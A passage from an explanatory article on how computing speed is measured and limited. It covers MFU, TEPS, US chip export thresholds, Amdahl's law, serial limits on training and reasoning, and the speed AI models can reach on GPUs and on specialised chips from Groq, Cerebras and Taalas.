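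When a chip processes a prompt, it has all the tokens from the start and can use each weight for all of them in one pass, so a single long prompt can keep the arithmetic units busy. The same H100 can therefore be limited by its FLOP/s while it processes a prompt and by its memory bandwidth while it generates the answer.

A simple formula of this kind can be accurate enough to be useful if it includes the other main limits. *LIMINAL*, a model of token generation that also accounts for memory capacity and communication between chips, predicted the speed of existing hardware with an average error of 7.6%. *RooflineBench* (2026) applies the roofline to language models on personal devices, using measured peak speed and bandwidth instead of the advertised values.

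### How much of the peak goes into training

For training, developers usually report model FLOP utilisation (MFU), the share of the hardware's peak that goes into the arithmetic that the model needs. By the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

MFU = (6 × parameters × tokens processed per second) ÷ (peak FLOP/s of all the chips)

The numerator of MFU leaves out arithmetic that the model doesn't strictly need. To save memory, for example, developers often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. The repeated work keeps the chips busy but doesn't raise MFU.

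Meta reported a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1 405B, which it trained in 2024 on up to 16,384 H100s. Utilization was lowest in the training stage with the longest texts. At 40%, an H100 delivers about 400 trillion FLOP/s. The rest of the capacity goes unused while chips wait for memory, for results from other chips or for their turn in the sequence of layers.

MFU also depends on which peak is in the denominator. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, also in 2024, on H800s, a version of the H100 with the same peak in low precision but slower links between chips. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek reported 14.8 trillion training tokens and 2.664 million chip-hours for the main stage. By the 6-FLOP rule, that comes to about 343 trillion FLOP/s per chip, or 35% of the 16-bit peak. But DeepSeek did most of the matrix multiplication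 in 8-bit numbers, and the same rate is only 17% of the 8-bit peak. The length and cost of training depend on how many tokens the chips process each second, so the lower percentage doesn't mean that DeepSeek would have done better with 16-bit numbers.

### Traversed edges per second

Some programs do almost no arithmetic. For example, finding everyone within three steps of one person in a social network means looking up that person's contacts, then their contacts, and so on. Traversed edges per second (TEPS) measures the speed of this kind of work. The Graph500 ranking uses TEPS to score a benchmark in which a machine starts at one point of a huge artificial network (a graph) and follows its links (edges) outward until it has reached every point it can. A machine that covers 16 billion links in two seconds scores 8 billion TEPS.

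Like memory bandwidth, TEPS measures data movement, but the data is scattered. The weights of a neural network lie in memory in a known order, so the chip can fetch them in long runs. A link in a graph can lead to any part of memory, including memory on another node, and the machine must read the link before it can locate the next piece of data. TEPS therefore depends heavily on delays in fetching data and on the network between nodes, which makes it a poor guide to how fast a machine runs today's language models. It is more relevant to simulations of the brain, and the research group AI Impacts has estimated the brain's TEPS by treating neurons as points and synapses as links.

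### Export rules as a test of the measures

The United States restricts exports of AI chips to China, so its Commerce Department has had to choose a measure and write it into law. The main one is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

The formula uses the peak dense rate, so sparse ratings don't affect it, and the chip's score is the highest value at any precision.

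Multiplying by the number of bits removes much of the inflation that comes from low precision. An H100 does 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 at either precision. A Rubin chip scores 140,000 in both FP8 and FP4. The rule takes the highest value because the same chip would score only 2,112 in FP64.

The rules of October 2023 required a licence for chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. They also covered many data-centre chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800, depending on their performance per square millimetre. Nvidia then designed the H20 for the Chinese market. It does 148 trillion FP16 operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, just below the lower limit and 15% of the H100's. But it can read 4 trillion bytes a second from memory, 19% more than the H100.

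By the roofline formula, the H20 is much slower than the H100 at training and at reading long prompts, where arithmetic is the limit, but faster at generating text for one user. With Llama 2 7B, its ceiling for one user is about 286 tokens a second, compared with 240 for the H100. In the example of 50 users with 1,000 tokens each, its ceiling is about 5,000 tokens a second in total, compared with 4,200. The H20's low TPP reflected its weakness at training but not its strength at inference, which became more important as reasoning models began to produce thousands of tokens for each answer.

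The government later added bandwidth to its criteria. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth needed a licence, but that summer it said it would grant licences. In January 2026 the Commerce Department said it would consider applications to export a chip to China case by case if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6.5 trillion bytes a second. The H200, an H100 with faster memory, meets both conditions. Rubin's TPP is almost seven times the limit, and its memory bandwidth is three times the limit.

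Even two limits don't work equally well for every design. The bandwidth limit applies to DRAM, the separate memory chips that sit beside most AI processors. The first chip from the American company Groq has no DRAM. It stores model weights in 230 million bytes of memory on the processor itself, which it can read at about 80 trillion bytes a second, 24 times the H100's rate. Its TPP is about 6,000. Under the January 2026 limits, its DRAM bandwidth would count as zero, although groups of these chips produce tokens very quickly. Each chip has so little memory that running Llama 2 7B takes at least 61 chips, so a limit based on on-chip bandwidth could overstate what one chip can do. This design is no longer rare, since Nvidia now sells racks of Groq chips to work alongside Rubin.

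These differences are a reason to use a separate measure for each chip architecture. A regulator could judge chips with external memory by TPP and DRAM bandwidth, and chips like Groq's by the performance of the smallest group of them that can hold a large model. But someone would have to decide which category each chip belongs to, and manufacturers would have a reason to design chips that fall between categories. LineShine's LX2 is a general-purpose processor, but it has matrix units like an accelerator's and about as much memory bandwidth as an H20. Timing a standard set of AI models on each chip would avoid categories, but the results would also depend on the software, so a chip that tested below the limit could exceed it a year later with better software.

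## When more processors cannot replace faster steps

One computer that does 100 million FLOP/s can finish a job sooner than a thousand computers that do 1 million FLOP/s each, even though the thousand have ten times the total throughput. Which finishes first depends on how much of the job has to be done in order.

The single computer needs 10 seconds for a job of a billion operations, whatever the job's structure. If the job consists of independent pieces, such as testing a long list of passwords, the thousand computers can split it and finish in 1 second. If every operation needs the result of the one before, only one of the thousand can work at a time, and the job takes 1,000 seconds.

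The thousand computers finish first only if less than about 0.9% of the operations have to run in sequence, and even that assumes they can exchange data instantly. If the share is 1%, they spend 10 seconds on those operations and about another second on everything else, so they finish later.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl argued that the serial part of a program limits what extra processors can achieve. The formula that now carries his name is:

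speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Here s is the share of the work that must run in sequence and N is the number of processors. If a program takes one hour on one processor, its serial part still takes s hours on N processors. The other 1 − s hours shrink at best by a factor of N.

With a serial share of 1%, the law gives these speed-ups over one processor of the original speed:

| Processors | Speed-up | Speed-up if every step is also twice as fast |
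|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 18.3 |
| 100 | 50.3 | 100.5 |
| 1,000 | 91.0 | 182 |
| 10,000 | 99.0 | 198 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99 | 199.98 |

A million processors do the job 99.99 times as fast as one, and two million do it 99.995 times as fast. Doubling the speed of every step makes the whole job run twice as fast with any number of processors, because it shortens the serial part too.

By this formula, LineShine, which has 13.8 million cores, could use half its capacity only if no more than about one part in 14 million of a program were serial. Yet it sustained 80% of its peak on the HPL benchmark.

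### Larger problems for larger machines

In 1988 John Gustafson pointed out that people seldom use a larger machine to solve the same problem in less time. They use it to solve a larger problem in about the same time, and the parallel part of the work usually grows faster than the serial part. His version of the formula starts from the time the job takes on the parallel machine:

scaled speed-up = s′ + (1 − s′) × N

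The serial share s′ is now a share of the parallel machine's running time. If a machine with a million processors spends 1% of its time on serial work, the scaled speed-up is about 990,000.

This is consistent with Amdahl's law. A single processor would take so long on the parallel part of such a large job that the serial part would be only about one hundred-millionth of the total time. Amdahl's formula also gives 990,000 for that value of s.

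HPL is an example of a problem that can be enlarged to suit the machine. Doubling the number of unknowns doubles the number of sequential steps but multiplies the arithmetic by eight, so each step has four times as much work to divide among processors. This is how LineShine could keep most of its cores busy.

Engineers call it weak scaling when the problem grows with the number of processors, and strong scaling when extra processors make a fixed problem finish sooner. Gustafson's argument is about weak scaling, so it doesn't help someone who needs the same answer faster. It also assumes that the serial part stays small as the problem grows. In a weather simulation, halving the distance between grid points in all three dimensions gives the processors eight times as many points to share, but it usually also requires halving the time step, which doubles the number of sequential steps in each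 simulated day.

### Simulating atoms one step at a time

Molecular dynamics, which simulates how atoms move, has run into this limit. The program calculates the force on each atom from its neighbours, moves every atom a tiny distance, and repeats the calculation with the new positions. Each step covers about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second), so a millisecond of simulated time takes about a trillion steps. More processors can handle more atoms, but they can't start a step before the previous one is complete.

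*Breaking the mold* (Perez, Thompson and colleagues, 2024) collected record simulation speeds going back to 1964, when a step for 250 particles took 40 seconds. From 1970 to 2005 the record rose about tenfold each decade, closely following clock speed. After about 2010 it levelled off between 10,000 and 100,000 steps a second, although supercomputers kept gaining throughput. The exception was Anton, a series of machines with circuits built specifically for simulating biological molecules.

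In 2024, a team from three American national laboratories and the chip company Cerebras ran molecular dynamics simulations on a different kind of general-purpose hardware, the Wafer-Scale Engine. It is a single processor with 850,000 cores, cut from a whole silicon wafer. According to *Breaking the Molecular Dynamics Timescale Barrier Using a Wafer-Scale System* (2024), it ran 179 times as many time steps per second as Frontier, then the top-ranked supercomputer. Cerebras (2024) puts the speed at about 270,000 steps per second for 800,000 atoms. Each step therefore took less than 4 microseconds on the wafer and about 660 microseconds on Frontier.

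A faster clock doesn't explain the difference. In a later run on the same model of chip, Perez and colleagues counted 743 cycles per step at 1.144 million steps a second, which works out to a clock of 0.85 gigahertz. That is less than half the 2 gigahertz of Frontier's main processors.

The difference came from the delays between arithmetic operations. Each core on the wafer can read its own small memory in one cycle and pass a message to a neighbouring core in one more. The team gave each atom its own core and placed neighbouring atoms on nearby cores, so the new positions travelled only a short distance.

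On Frontier, the main processor has to launch each round of work on the accelerators, and each launch takes a certain amount of time however little work there is. The accelerators then have to exchange the atoms' positions over a network. The launches seem to have slowed the simulation more than the network did. Perez and colleagues found that Frontier simulated less than 0.3 microseconds a day even when the group of atoms was small enough to fit on a single accelerator chip and needed no network.

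Better software has since widened the gap. Sandia National Laboratories, one of the three laboratories, later put it at 457 times, according to insideHPC's *Sandia* (2024). Perez and colleagues then went further by spreading the work for each atom over several cores. The table gives their results for tantalum, a metal. Each run used about 800,000 cores. An atom-step is one atom moved forward by one step.

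| Cores per atom | Atoms | Steps per second | Atom-steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800,000 | 700,000 | 560 billion |
| 2 | 400,000 | 912,000 | 365 billion |
| 4 | 200,000 | 1,144,000 | 229 billion |
| 6 | 133,333 | 1,060,000 | 141 billion |

Using four cores per atom instead of one made each step only 63% faster, and six cores were slower than four. Throughput fell with each successive row of the table.

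Frontier has far higher throughput than the wafer. Perez and colleagues extrapolated from runs on 128 of its 9,408 nodes and estimate that the whole machine could do 25 trillion atom-steps a second, about 45 times the wafer's best, by simulating trillions of atoms at once. But simulating a millisecond would take Frontier about 21 years at the 1,500 steps a second from the original comparison, while the wafer would take about ten days at its top speed.

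The comparison is uneven in two ways, but neither comes close to explaining a factor of 179. First, the wafer used 32-bit numbers and Frontier used 64-bit ones, although the peak speed of Frontier's accelerators is the same at either precision. Second, the simulation suited the wafer because the atoms interact only with close neighbours. A simulation of tungsten, in which the program has to consider 59 neighbours per atom instead of 14, ran at no more than 503,000 steps a second.

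### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that machine learning faces the same kind of limit, because more parallel computation isn't enough for many important problems, including reasoning and decision-making, and progress on them needs more steps in sequence.

The argument starts from the premise that some problems are inherently serial. To make this precise, Liu and colleagues ask how the number of sequential steps grows with the size of the problem, given plenty of processors. Adding a million numbers takes only 20 rounds, because the processors can add them in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on. Adding a billion takes only ten more.

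Liu and colleagues call a problem parallel if a circuit of simple logic gates can solve it within limits on width and depth. The width, or number of gates side by side, may grow no faster than a fixed power of the input size. The depth, or number of gates in a row, may grow no faster than a fixed power of the logarithm of the input size. They call every other problem inherently serial.

A standard example is working out the output of a large circuit from its gates and inputs. Each gate is easy to evaluate, but there seems to be no general way to find the value of a late gate without first working through the earlier ones. A fast parallel method for this problem would lead to one for every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows as a power of the input size. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

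Liu and colleagues connect this to practical tasks. Colliding billiard balls can act as logic gates, so predicting where a set of balls will end up can be as hard as predicting the output of an arbitrary computer. They make a similar case for mathematical word problems, where each intermediate quantity depends on earlier ones, and for choosing actions whose consequences unfold over many steps.

Their other premise is that a neural network with a fixed number of layers performs the same number of sequential steps on every forward pass, however long or hard the input. Making the layers wider adds computation but no depth. Liu and colleagues cite proofs that this restricts transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to problems that constant-depth circuits can solve. Extra width can sometimes make up for missing depth, but it may have to grow exponentially with the size of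 the problem.

If both premises hold, a single pass through a fixed network can't in general solve an inherently serial problem, no matter how many chips share the work. Liu and colleagues conclude that hardware designers should invest in processors with high clock rates and less data movement, such as Cerebras's wafer-scale chips.

Liu and colleagues' conclusion that today's networks are "provably incapable" of solving these problems in general depends on the unproven belief that some problems computers can solve efficiently are inherently serial. The theory also concerns how the required depth grows with problem size. A network with 100 layers may be deep enough for a word problem with ten steps, so the theory doesn't show that any particular network is incapable of a particular task.

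One of the experiments that Liu and colleagues cite does suggest that depth matters at practical sizes. In a simulated humanoid control task, a network with eight layers of width 256 did better than one with four layers of width 4,096. The shallower network had roughly 128 times as many weights, since the number of weights in a layer grows with the square of its width.

### Chain of thought as serial computation

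A language model can get around its fixed depth through chain-of-thought reasoning, in which it writes out intermediate steps before giving an answer. Each new token becomes part of the input for the next forward pass, so a result from the last layer can return to the first. A model with 100 layers runs 100 layers in sequence in one pass, and up to a million over a chain of 10,000 tokens.

In the circuit problem, for example, the model can write down the value of the first gate, use it to find the next, and continue until it reaches the output. Each pass only has to look up a few earlier values and apply one simple rule. Liu and colleagues cite proofs that transformers can solve inherently serial problems this way if the chain can grow with the size of the problem.

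However, a token carries little information from one pass to the next. Choosing one from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys about 17 bits, and the first layer of the next pass receives nothing else that the last layer computed. The chain adds useful depth only if the model writes down the intermediate results it will need.

Repeating a network many times may not be enough either. Diffusion models, which most image generators use, start from random noise and refine it over many passes. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, even unlimited passes let such a model solve only the kinds of problem that its underlying network could solve in constant depth. They also cite an image generator whose images stopped improving after about 300 passes. The proof assumes a well-trained network with the standard training objective, so other designs that refine their output over many passes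 might not have this limit.

Tests of language models fit the hypothesis fairly well. Liu and colleagues cite Aggarwal and Welleck, who found that models using the same number of tokens did better on mathematics problems when they wrote one longer chain of reasoning than when they wrote several shorter ones and chose the most common answer by vote. Another group found that, on PhD-level science questions, longer chains kept improving accuracy until the model ran out of room for text, while the gains from voting levelled off.

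But voting is a crude way to use parallel computation. The separate attempts can't build on one another, and a correct answer loses if most attempts make the same mistake. Methods that split a problem into parts, or check each attempt and keep the best, could do better, so the results show that length beats voting but not that it beats every parallel method.

*Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025) applies the idea to training, with a network that has to process its inputs in order. Current hardware runs this network inefficiently, because each chip gets small pieces of work one after another and has to wait for memory. A developer who wants more serial depth may therefore have to accept much lower hardware utilization, at least until chips suit this kind of work better.

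### Approximations and hidden parallelism

Some problems that seem to require sequential steps can be solved in parallel with a better method. When people add two long numbers by hand, they work from right to left because each column may need a carry from the one before. Adding 64-digit binary numbers this way would take 64 sequential steps. Circuits in chips instead work out, for every group of digits at once, whether it would create a carry or pass one on, then combine those results in about six rounds.

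Liu and colleagues accept two related limits on their argument. A problem can be inherently serial in its hardest cases even though a parallel method handles most cases in practice. An approximate answer may also be enough, and finding one can take far fewer steps than finding an exact answer.

Molecular dynamics gives some idea of how far approximation can go. Researchers who only want a material's average properties can replace one long simulation with many short ones, and the volunteer project Folding@home also splits its simulations into pieces. Perez and colleagues write that such methods have been very successful for averages. But many of them add artificial forces, which distort how the material changes over time. More careful methods can recover slow changes, but they often need expert knowledge of the material, and they lose efficiency when its behaviour is complicated.

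Very hard search problems are a different kind of exception. If the only known method is to try an enormous number of combinations, the obstacle is the total amount of computation, which can be divided among processors. Some intellectual work, such as screening thousands of possible drugs, resembles this, unlike a long proof in which each lemma depends on the last. Liu and colleagues don't estimate what share of ordinary cognitive work is serial. By Amdahl's law, that share limits how much an AI system could gain from more chips, and even a few per cent would reduce the possible gain greatly.

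### Updates in sequence: the critical batch size

Many processors can usually share the work of training, but part of it is serial. The chips update the weights once per batch of training text, and the next batch starts from the updated weights. Training on 10 trillion tokens in batches of 4 million therefore takes 2.5 million updates in sequence.

Larger batches mean fewer updates and let more chips work in parallel. They also give a more accurate estimate of how the weights should change. The critical batch size is roughly the point beyond which adding more text to a batch hardly improves that estimate.

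Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, use a formula from earlier work by McCandlish and colleagues:

improvement per update = maximum improvement / (1 + critical batch size / batch size)

The maximum is what an infinitely large batch would achieve. The table applies the formula to batches of different sizes and compares the benefit of each token with its benefit in a very small batch.

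| Batch size, relative to the critical size | Improvement per update, share of maximum | Benefit per token, share of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 91% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 91% | 9% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% |

Raising the batch size from the critical size to ten times that uses ten times as much computation per update but makes each update only 1.8 times as effective. As in Amdahl's law, the speedup from each extra processor falls towards zero.

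The critical batch size grows during training, because the better a model already is, the more data it takes to determine which changes would still improve it. It also seems to be larger for larger training runs, but estimates of how much larger differ. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that it grows roughly with the cube root of the number of training tokens, so 100 times as many tokens would take about 22 times as many updates. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a formula that Zhang and colleagues fitted to experiments. In that formula, the critical batch size grows with the 0.47th power of the number of tokens, so 100 times as many tokens would take about 11 times as many updates.

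The training method probably also affects the critical batch size. For a run of 10.4 billion tokens, Zhang and colleagues' formula gives a critical size of about 1.2 million tokens. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports a test of that length with a different way of updating the weights. Batches of up to 2 million tokens gave almost the same final error as smaller ones, which suggests that the critical size was higher still. But the two figures may use different thresholds for how much lost efficiency counts as critical, so the gap isn't firm evidence of a better method.

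*How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) distinguishes the critical batch size, the largest that is still efficient, from the optimal batch size, which gives the best final model. A developer may not want to train at the critical size, but the limit on parallelism depends on it.

### How delay limits the size of a training run

Within each update, the layers also have to run in order, forwards and then backwards. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph model a network of 100 blocks, with two matrix multiplications per block in each direction, which makes 400 multiplications in sequence per update. On Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100, they found that even a small multiplication took at least about 4.5 microseconds. They allow 9 microseconds for each one to include network delays, so an update takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.

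At that rate, the 2.5 million updates in the example above would take two and a half hours, whereas training actually takes weeks or months. At present, each multiplication involves so much arithmetic that the fixed delay barely matters. According to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, a multiplication typically took between 1 and 10 milliseconds on a single chip in the large training runs at the time they wrote.

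The delay becomes important if models keep growing. A common rule is to train a model on about 20 tokens per parameter, so a larger model needs more text and, unless the batches grow just as quickly, more updates. The largest run that fits into 90 days follows from a short calculation:

1. Ninety days has room for about 2.2 billion updates of 3.6 milliseconds.
2. With 4 million tokens in each update, that makes about 8.6 × 10^15 tokens.
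3. At 20 tokens per parameter, the model can have about 430 trillion parameters.
4. By the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the run takes about 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

No number of additional chips would allow a larger run in the same time under these assumptions. The limit is sensitive to them, however. Twice as many updates would allow twice as many parameters and twice as many tokens, and so four times as much computation. Halving the delay would therefore quadruple the limit, as would doubling the batch size or halving the number of layers. (The calculation keeps batch size and depth constant because Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect them to grow at similar rates, and only their ratio affects the result.)

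Efficiency would fall well before that point. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that above about 10^28 FLOP, roughly a hundred times the largest training run in 2024, chips would increasingly sit idle because memory and network links couldn't deliver data fast enough. At the growth rate of the time, developers would reach that size in about three years. More chips still help with a bandwidth shortage, because each one brings its own memory and network connections, but the gain is less than proportional, and there is no gain once fixed delays take up the whole running time.

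Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* puts the limit from delay at 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 FLOP. It also concludes that runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP will probably be possible by 2030, so other constraints should limit training first. Both estimates date from 2024. The newer work on batch sizes would raise the limit if it holds for much larger runs. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that more optimistic assumptions about batch size and model shape could raise the threshold for efficient training by about three orders of magnitude. They think faster connections between chips would add at most two.

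These estimates are for training on existing text. Developers also train reasoning models by having them attempt problems and rewarding good answers. The model has to generate each attempt token by token before it can be scored. If an attempt takes 50,000 tokens at 50 tokens a second, each update has to wait about 17 minutes, and 1,000 such updates in sequence take almost 12 days. More chips allow more attempts per update but don't shorten the wait. Developers can start new attempts before the last update is ready, but the model then learns partly from answers generated by an older version of itself.

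## Does a faster clock mean a faster mind?

When the steps of a task have to run in order, making each step faster speeds up the task, but adding processors doesn't. Electronic circuits switch millions of times as fast as brain cells fire. Some writers on AI have therefore expected digital minds to think thousands or even millions of times as fast as people.

### The argument from clock speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the usual figures in *Superintelligence* (2014), and AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces them. Neurons, the cells that carry signals in the brain, fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor ticks about 2 billion times a second, ten million times as often. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second or less, while processors can exchange them at the speed of light, 2.5 million times as fast.

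Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, has made the same comparison. Ege Erdil gives an example in the discussion below his post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. He writes that in a 2010 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that computers were held back only by running "spreadsheet algorithms" instead of the brain's algorithm. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) considers a mind sped up a million times, which would do about 19,000 years of thinking in a week.

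The hardware figures imply a mind that thinks ten million times as fast only if one clock cycle does about as much useful work as one firing of a neuron, and a computer can run the same train of thought at one step per cycle. A more cautious version of the argument allows 1,000 cycles for each firing, which still gives a 10,000-fold speedup for a 1-gigahertz chip over neurons that fire 100 times a second.

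Bostrom writes in this passage that slow neurons force the brain to work in parallel, so it can't quickly do anything that needs many sequential operations, as many important algorithms do. He draws the narrower conclusion that a mind combining the brain's pattern-matching with fast sequential processing could do many cognitive tasks far more efficiently, even if its pattern-matching ran no faster than a person's. Muehlhauser (2012) also thought that human-level AI would probably lead to vastly superhuman AI, but declined to assume that faster computers mean faster "thought".

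### 28 million cycles per token

Erdil objected in 2024 that a chip does nothing useful in a single cycle. His example is Nvidia's A100, which runs at up to 1.41 gigahertz.

1. Reading from the chip's fastest cache takes about 30 cycles, and reading from the next level takes 200 to 350.
2. These delays add up with others, such as the time it takes to launch the work. Any matrix multiplication, however small, takes at least 4.5 microseconds, or about 6,300 cycles.
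3. A multiplication that comes close to the chip's peak FLOP/s takes at least about 100 microseconds, or 141,000 cycles.
4. A typical language model has about 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications in sequence. One token therefore takes at least 200 × 100 microseconds, or 20 milliseconds.

The result is 50 tokens a second, which Erdil notes is not too far from human reading speed. Each token takes 20 milliseconds, or about 28 million clock cycles. A neuron at Bostrom's peak rate fires four times in that period.

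The clock comparison also leaves out how much happens in each step. If the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, as Erdil assumes, and takes 200 steps a second, each step contains 5 trillion operations. An H100 does about 570,000 operations per tick, so it needs almost nine million ticks to match one step of the brain, which cancels nearly all of its ten-million-fold advantage in clock speed.

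Erdil's limit of 50 tokens a second assumes that the operator wants to use most of the chip's arithmetic capacity. If every multiplication took only 4.5 microseconds, a token would take 0.9 milliseconds, and the model could produce about 1,100 a second. But memory bandwidth usually sets a lower limit, which *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) puts at about 145 tokens a second for one user of a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100.

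### The hundred-step rule

A commenter on Erdil's post objected that neuron firing rates are misleading in the same way as clock speeds, because people don't complete a useful thought between one firing and the next. Erdil agreed and said this was a reason not to use the comparison at all.

Reaction times indicate roughly how many successive neuron firings a simple thought takes. In the 1980s the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard used them to argue that the brain must work very differently from the AI programs of the time. According to *Computing with structured connectionist networks*, people can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. Neurons take a few milliseconds to compute anything, so the brain has time for only about a hundred steps in sequence. The best AI programs for these tasks needed millions of steps and were much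 less general.

This "hundred-step rule" can support either answer. A 2-gigahertz computer that could run the same hundred steps at one per cycle would recognise the picture in 50 nanoseconds. But if the brain needs only a hundred steps, each one must do an enormous amount of work, which makes it less plausible that a single cycle could replace a step.

A forward pass through the model in Erdil's example has about 200 multiplications in sequence, so its depth is similar to half a second of brain activity. The pass takes 20 milliseconds, which is 25 times faster. Producing a token isn't the same task as naming a picture, so the factor of 25 is only a rough guide, but it is probably a better estimate for that hardware than ten million. The rule also covers only quick reactions, and someone who thinks about a problem for an hour has time for 720,000 firings in sequence.

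### A circuit for every connection

Another commenter, an AI chip engineer, argued that dedicated circuits would avoid most of the delays that Erdil describes. A GPU, such as the A100 or H100, reuses the same arithmetic units for each layer and has to fetch new weights each time. The brain has separate physical connections for everything it computes, and engineers could in principle build a machine the same way, with one multiplier for each weight.

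The commenter estimates how much silicon the dedicated machine would need for a model with 175 billion weights, the size of OpenAI's GPT-3. From the H100's advertised speed and its clock, he or she calculates that the chip has about 564,000 multipliers, so the dedicated machine would need 310,384 times as much silicon. The real figure is probably about twice that, because the calculation halves the H100's sparse rating only once. It should halve the rating twice, once to get the dense rating and once because a multiplication and an addition count as two operations.

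In the commenter's example, a person takes 300 milliseconds to respond to something they see. Such a machine would do the same with 187 layers that take 10 cycles each, or 1,870 cycles in total. At the H100's clock speed, that takes about a microsecond, so the machine would respond about 280,000 times as fast as the person.

Erdil replied that the speed of light would slow down a machine of this size. His example was a chip with 10^15 multipliers, which would cover about 2 square kilometres. Light takes about 3 microseconds to travel one kilometre, so the whole chip could run at no more than about 300,000 cycles a second. That is only 300 times the 1,000 steps a second that the commenter assumed for the brain.

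The commenter answered that engineers would use thousands of separate chips, with a cluster for each layer and optical links between clusters. Each chip could then keep a fast clock. But signals would still take many cycles to travel from one cluster to the next, which would add to the delay for every token.

Distance matters much less for a model with 175 billion weights. Using Erdil's round figure of about 1,000 square millimetres per H100, 310,384 of them would cover about 310 square metres. Light crosses a square of that size in about 59 nanoseconds. With one crossing for each of 100 layers, a token would take about 6 microseconds, which allows 170,000 tokens a second. Cost is the more serious obstacle because, as the commenter concedes, the same silicon would be worth far more if many users shared it at lower speeds.

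In another reply, a commenter roughly calculates that a processor gives off about 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre and the brain about 0.01. The commenter argues that silicon therefore has room to run the brain's computations much faster, since engineers usually turn extra power into speed by raising the clock. But this assumes that someone first finds an efficient way to run those computations on a chip. Even then, the machine would have to get rid of the heat, which is what stopped clock speeds from rising.

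### How fast models run now

Some companies have since built chips that go part of the way towards dedicated circuits. The table compares them on Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. The H100 figure is an upper limit based on the chip's memory bandwidth and 16-bit weights. The other speeds come from The Weekly Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*.

| Hardware | Where the weights are | Tokens per second, one user | Time per token |
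|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | In separate memory chips | 209 at most | 4.8 milliseconds |
| Groq | In memory on the processors | About 600 | 1.7 milliseconds |
| Cerebras | In memory on one wafer | About 2,000 | 0.5 milliseconds |
| Taalas HC1 | Built into the circuits | About 17,000 | 0.06 milliseconds |

The HC1 chip, which the Canadian start-up Taalas announced in February 2026, produces a token in less time than Erdil allows for one efficient matrix multiplication. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* points out that the speed is the manufacturer's own figure. But anyone can try the public demonstration, and Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, found it so fast that a video of it would look like a screenshot.

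Comparing these speeds with Erdil's 50 tokens a second isn't quite fair, because Llama 3.1 8B has only 32 layers. The 70-billion-parameter version has 80, which is closer to his example. In August 2024, Cerebras was offering that version at 450 tokens a second (Willison, 2024, *Cerebras Inference*), nine times the limit Erdil had given only months earlier.

His figure is more accurate for GPUs. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) finds that even the fastest chips with separate memory can run a 16-bit model with 70 billion parameters at only a few tens of tokens a second for a single user. Chat services often aim for even lower speeds, which lets operators serve more users at once. *Human-Less LLM Serving* gives typical targets of 50 to 100 milliseconds per token, or 10 to 20 tokens a second.

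Operators can make a model generate text faster by storing its weights in 4 bits instead of 16, which cuts the time the GPU takes to read them to a quarter. By that calculation, the H100's memory bandwidth would allow about 96 tokens a second for the 70-billion-parameter model instead of 24. Operators can also split the model among several chips that read their parts at the same time, although the chips then have to exchange results in every layer.

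*LIMINAL* models a system of 128 linked chips and finds that two to four times the memory bandwidth would give each user much faster output. Beyond that, the gains shrink because the chips spend a growing share of their time waiting for each other. If each token requires 200 exchanges between chips at 5 microseconds each, for example, the waiting alone takes a millisecond, so the system could not exceed 1,000 tokens a second at any bandwidth.

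Each way of speeding up a model's output for a single user has a drawback. On a GPU, the main one is smaller batches, because a chip that serves one person leaves most of its arithmetic units idle. Groq's and Cerebras's designs need a lot of silicon to hold a model. Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits would take at least 70 of Groq's first-generation chips. Cerebras's wafer is 57 times the size of an H100 but holds only 44 billion bytes, so the 70-billion-parameter model would take at least four wafers at 16 bits.

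CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026) reports that the HC1 costs a twentieth as much to build as the Cerebras chip and uses a tenth of the power, but it can run only the model built into its circuits. Users can still change how much text the model takes in at once and add small adjustments to its weights. To fit everything on one chip, Taalas stores each weight in 3 or 6 bits, which loses some precision. The model was already a year and a half old when Taalas announced the chip.

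Larger models need more of these chips. The HC1 is almost as big as an H100 and holds 8 billion parameters, so a model with a trillion would need about 125 of them. Taalas claims 12,000 tokens a second per user for DeepSeek's R1 on 30 chips, according to Wccftech's *This new AI chipmaker Taalas hard wires AI models into silicon*. R1 has 671 billion parameters, so each chip would hold about 22 billion, nearly three times as many as the HC1. The claim therefore seems to depend on a denser design.

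### Words per second and finished tasks

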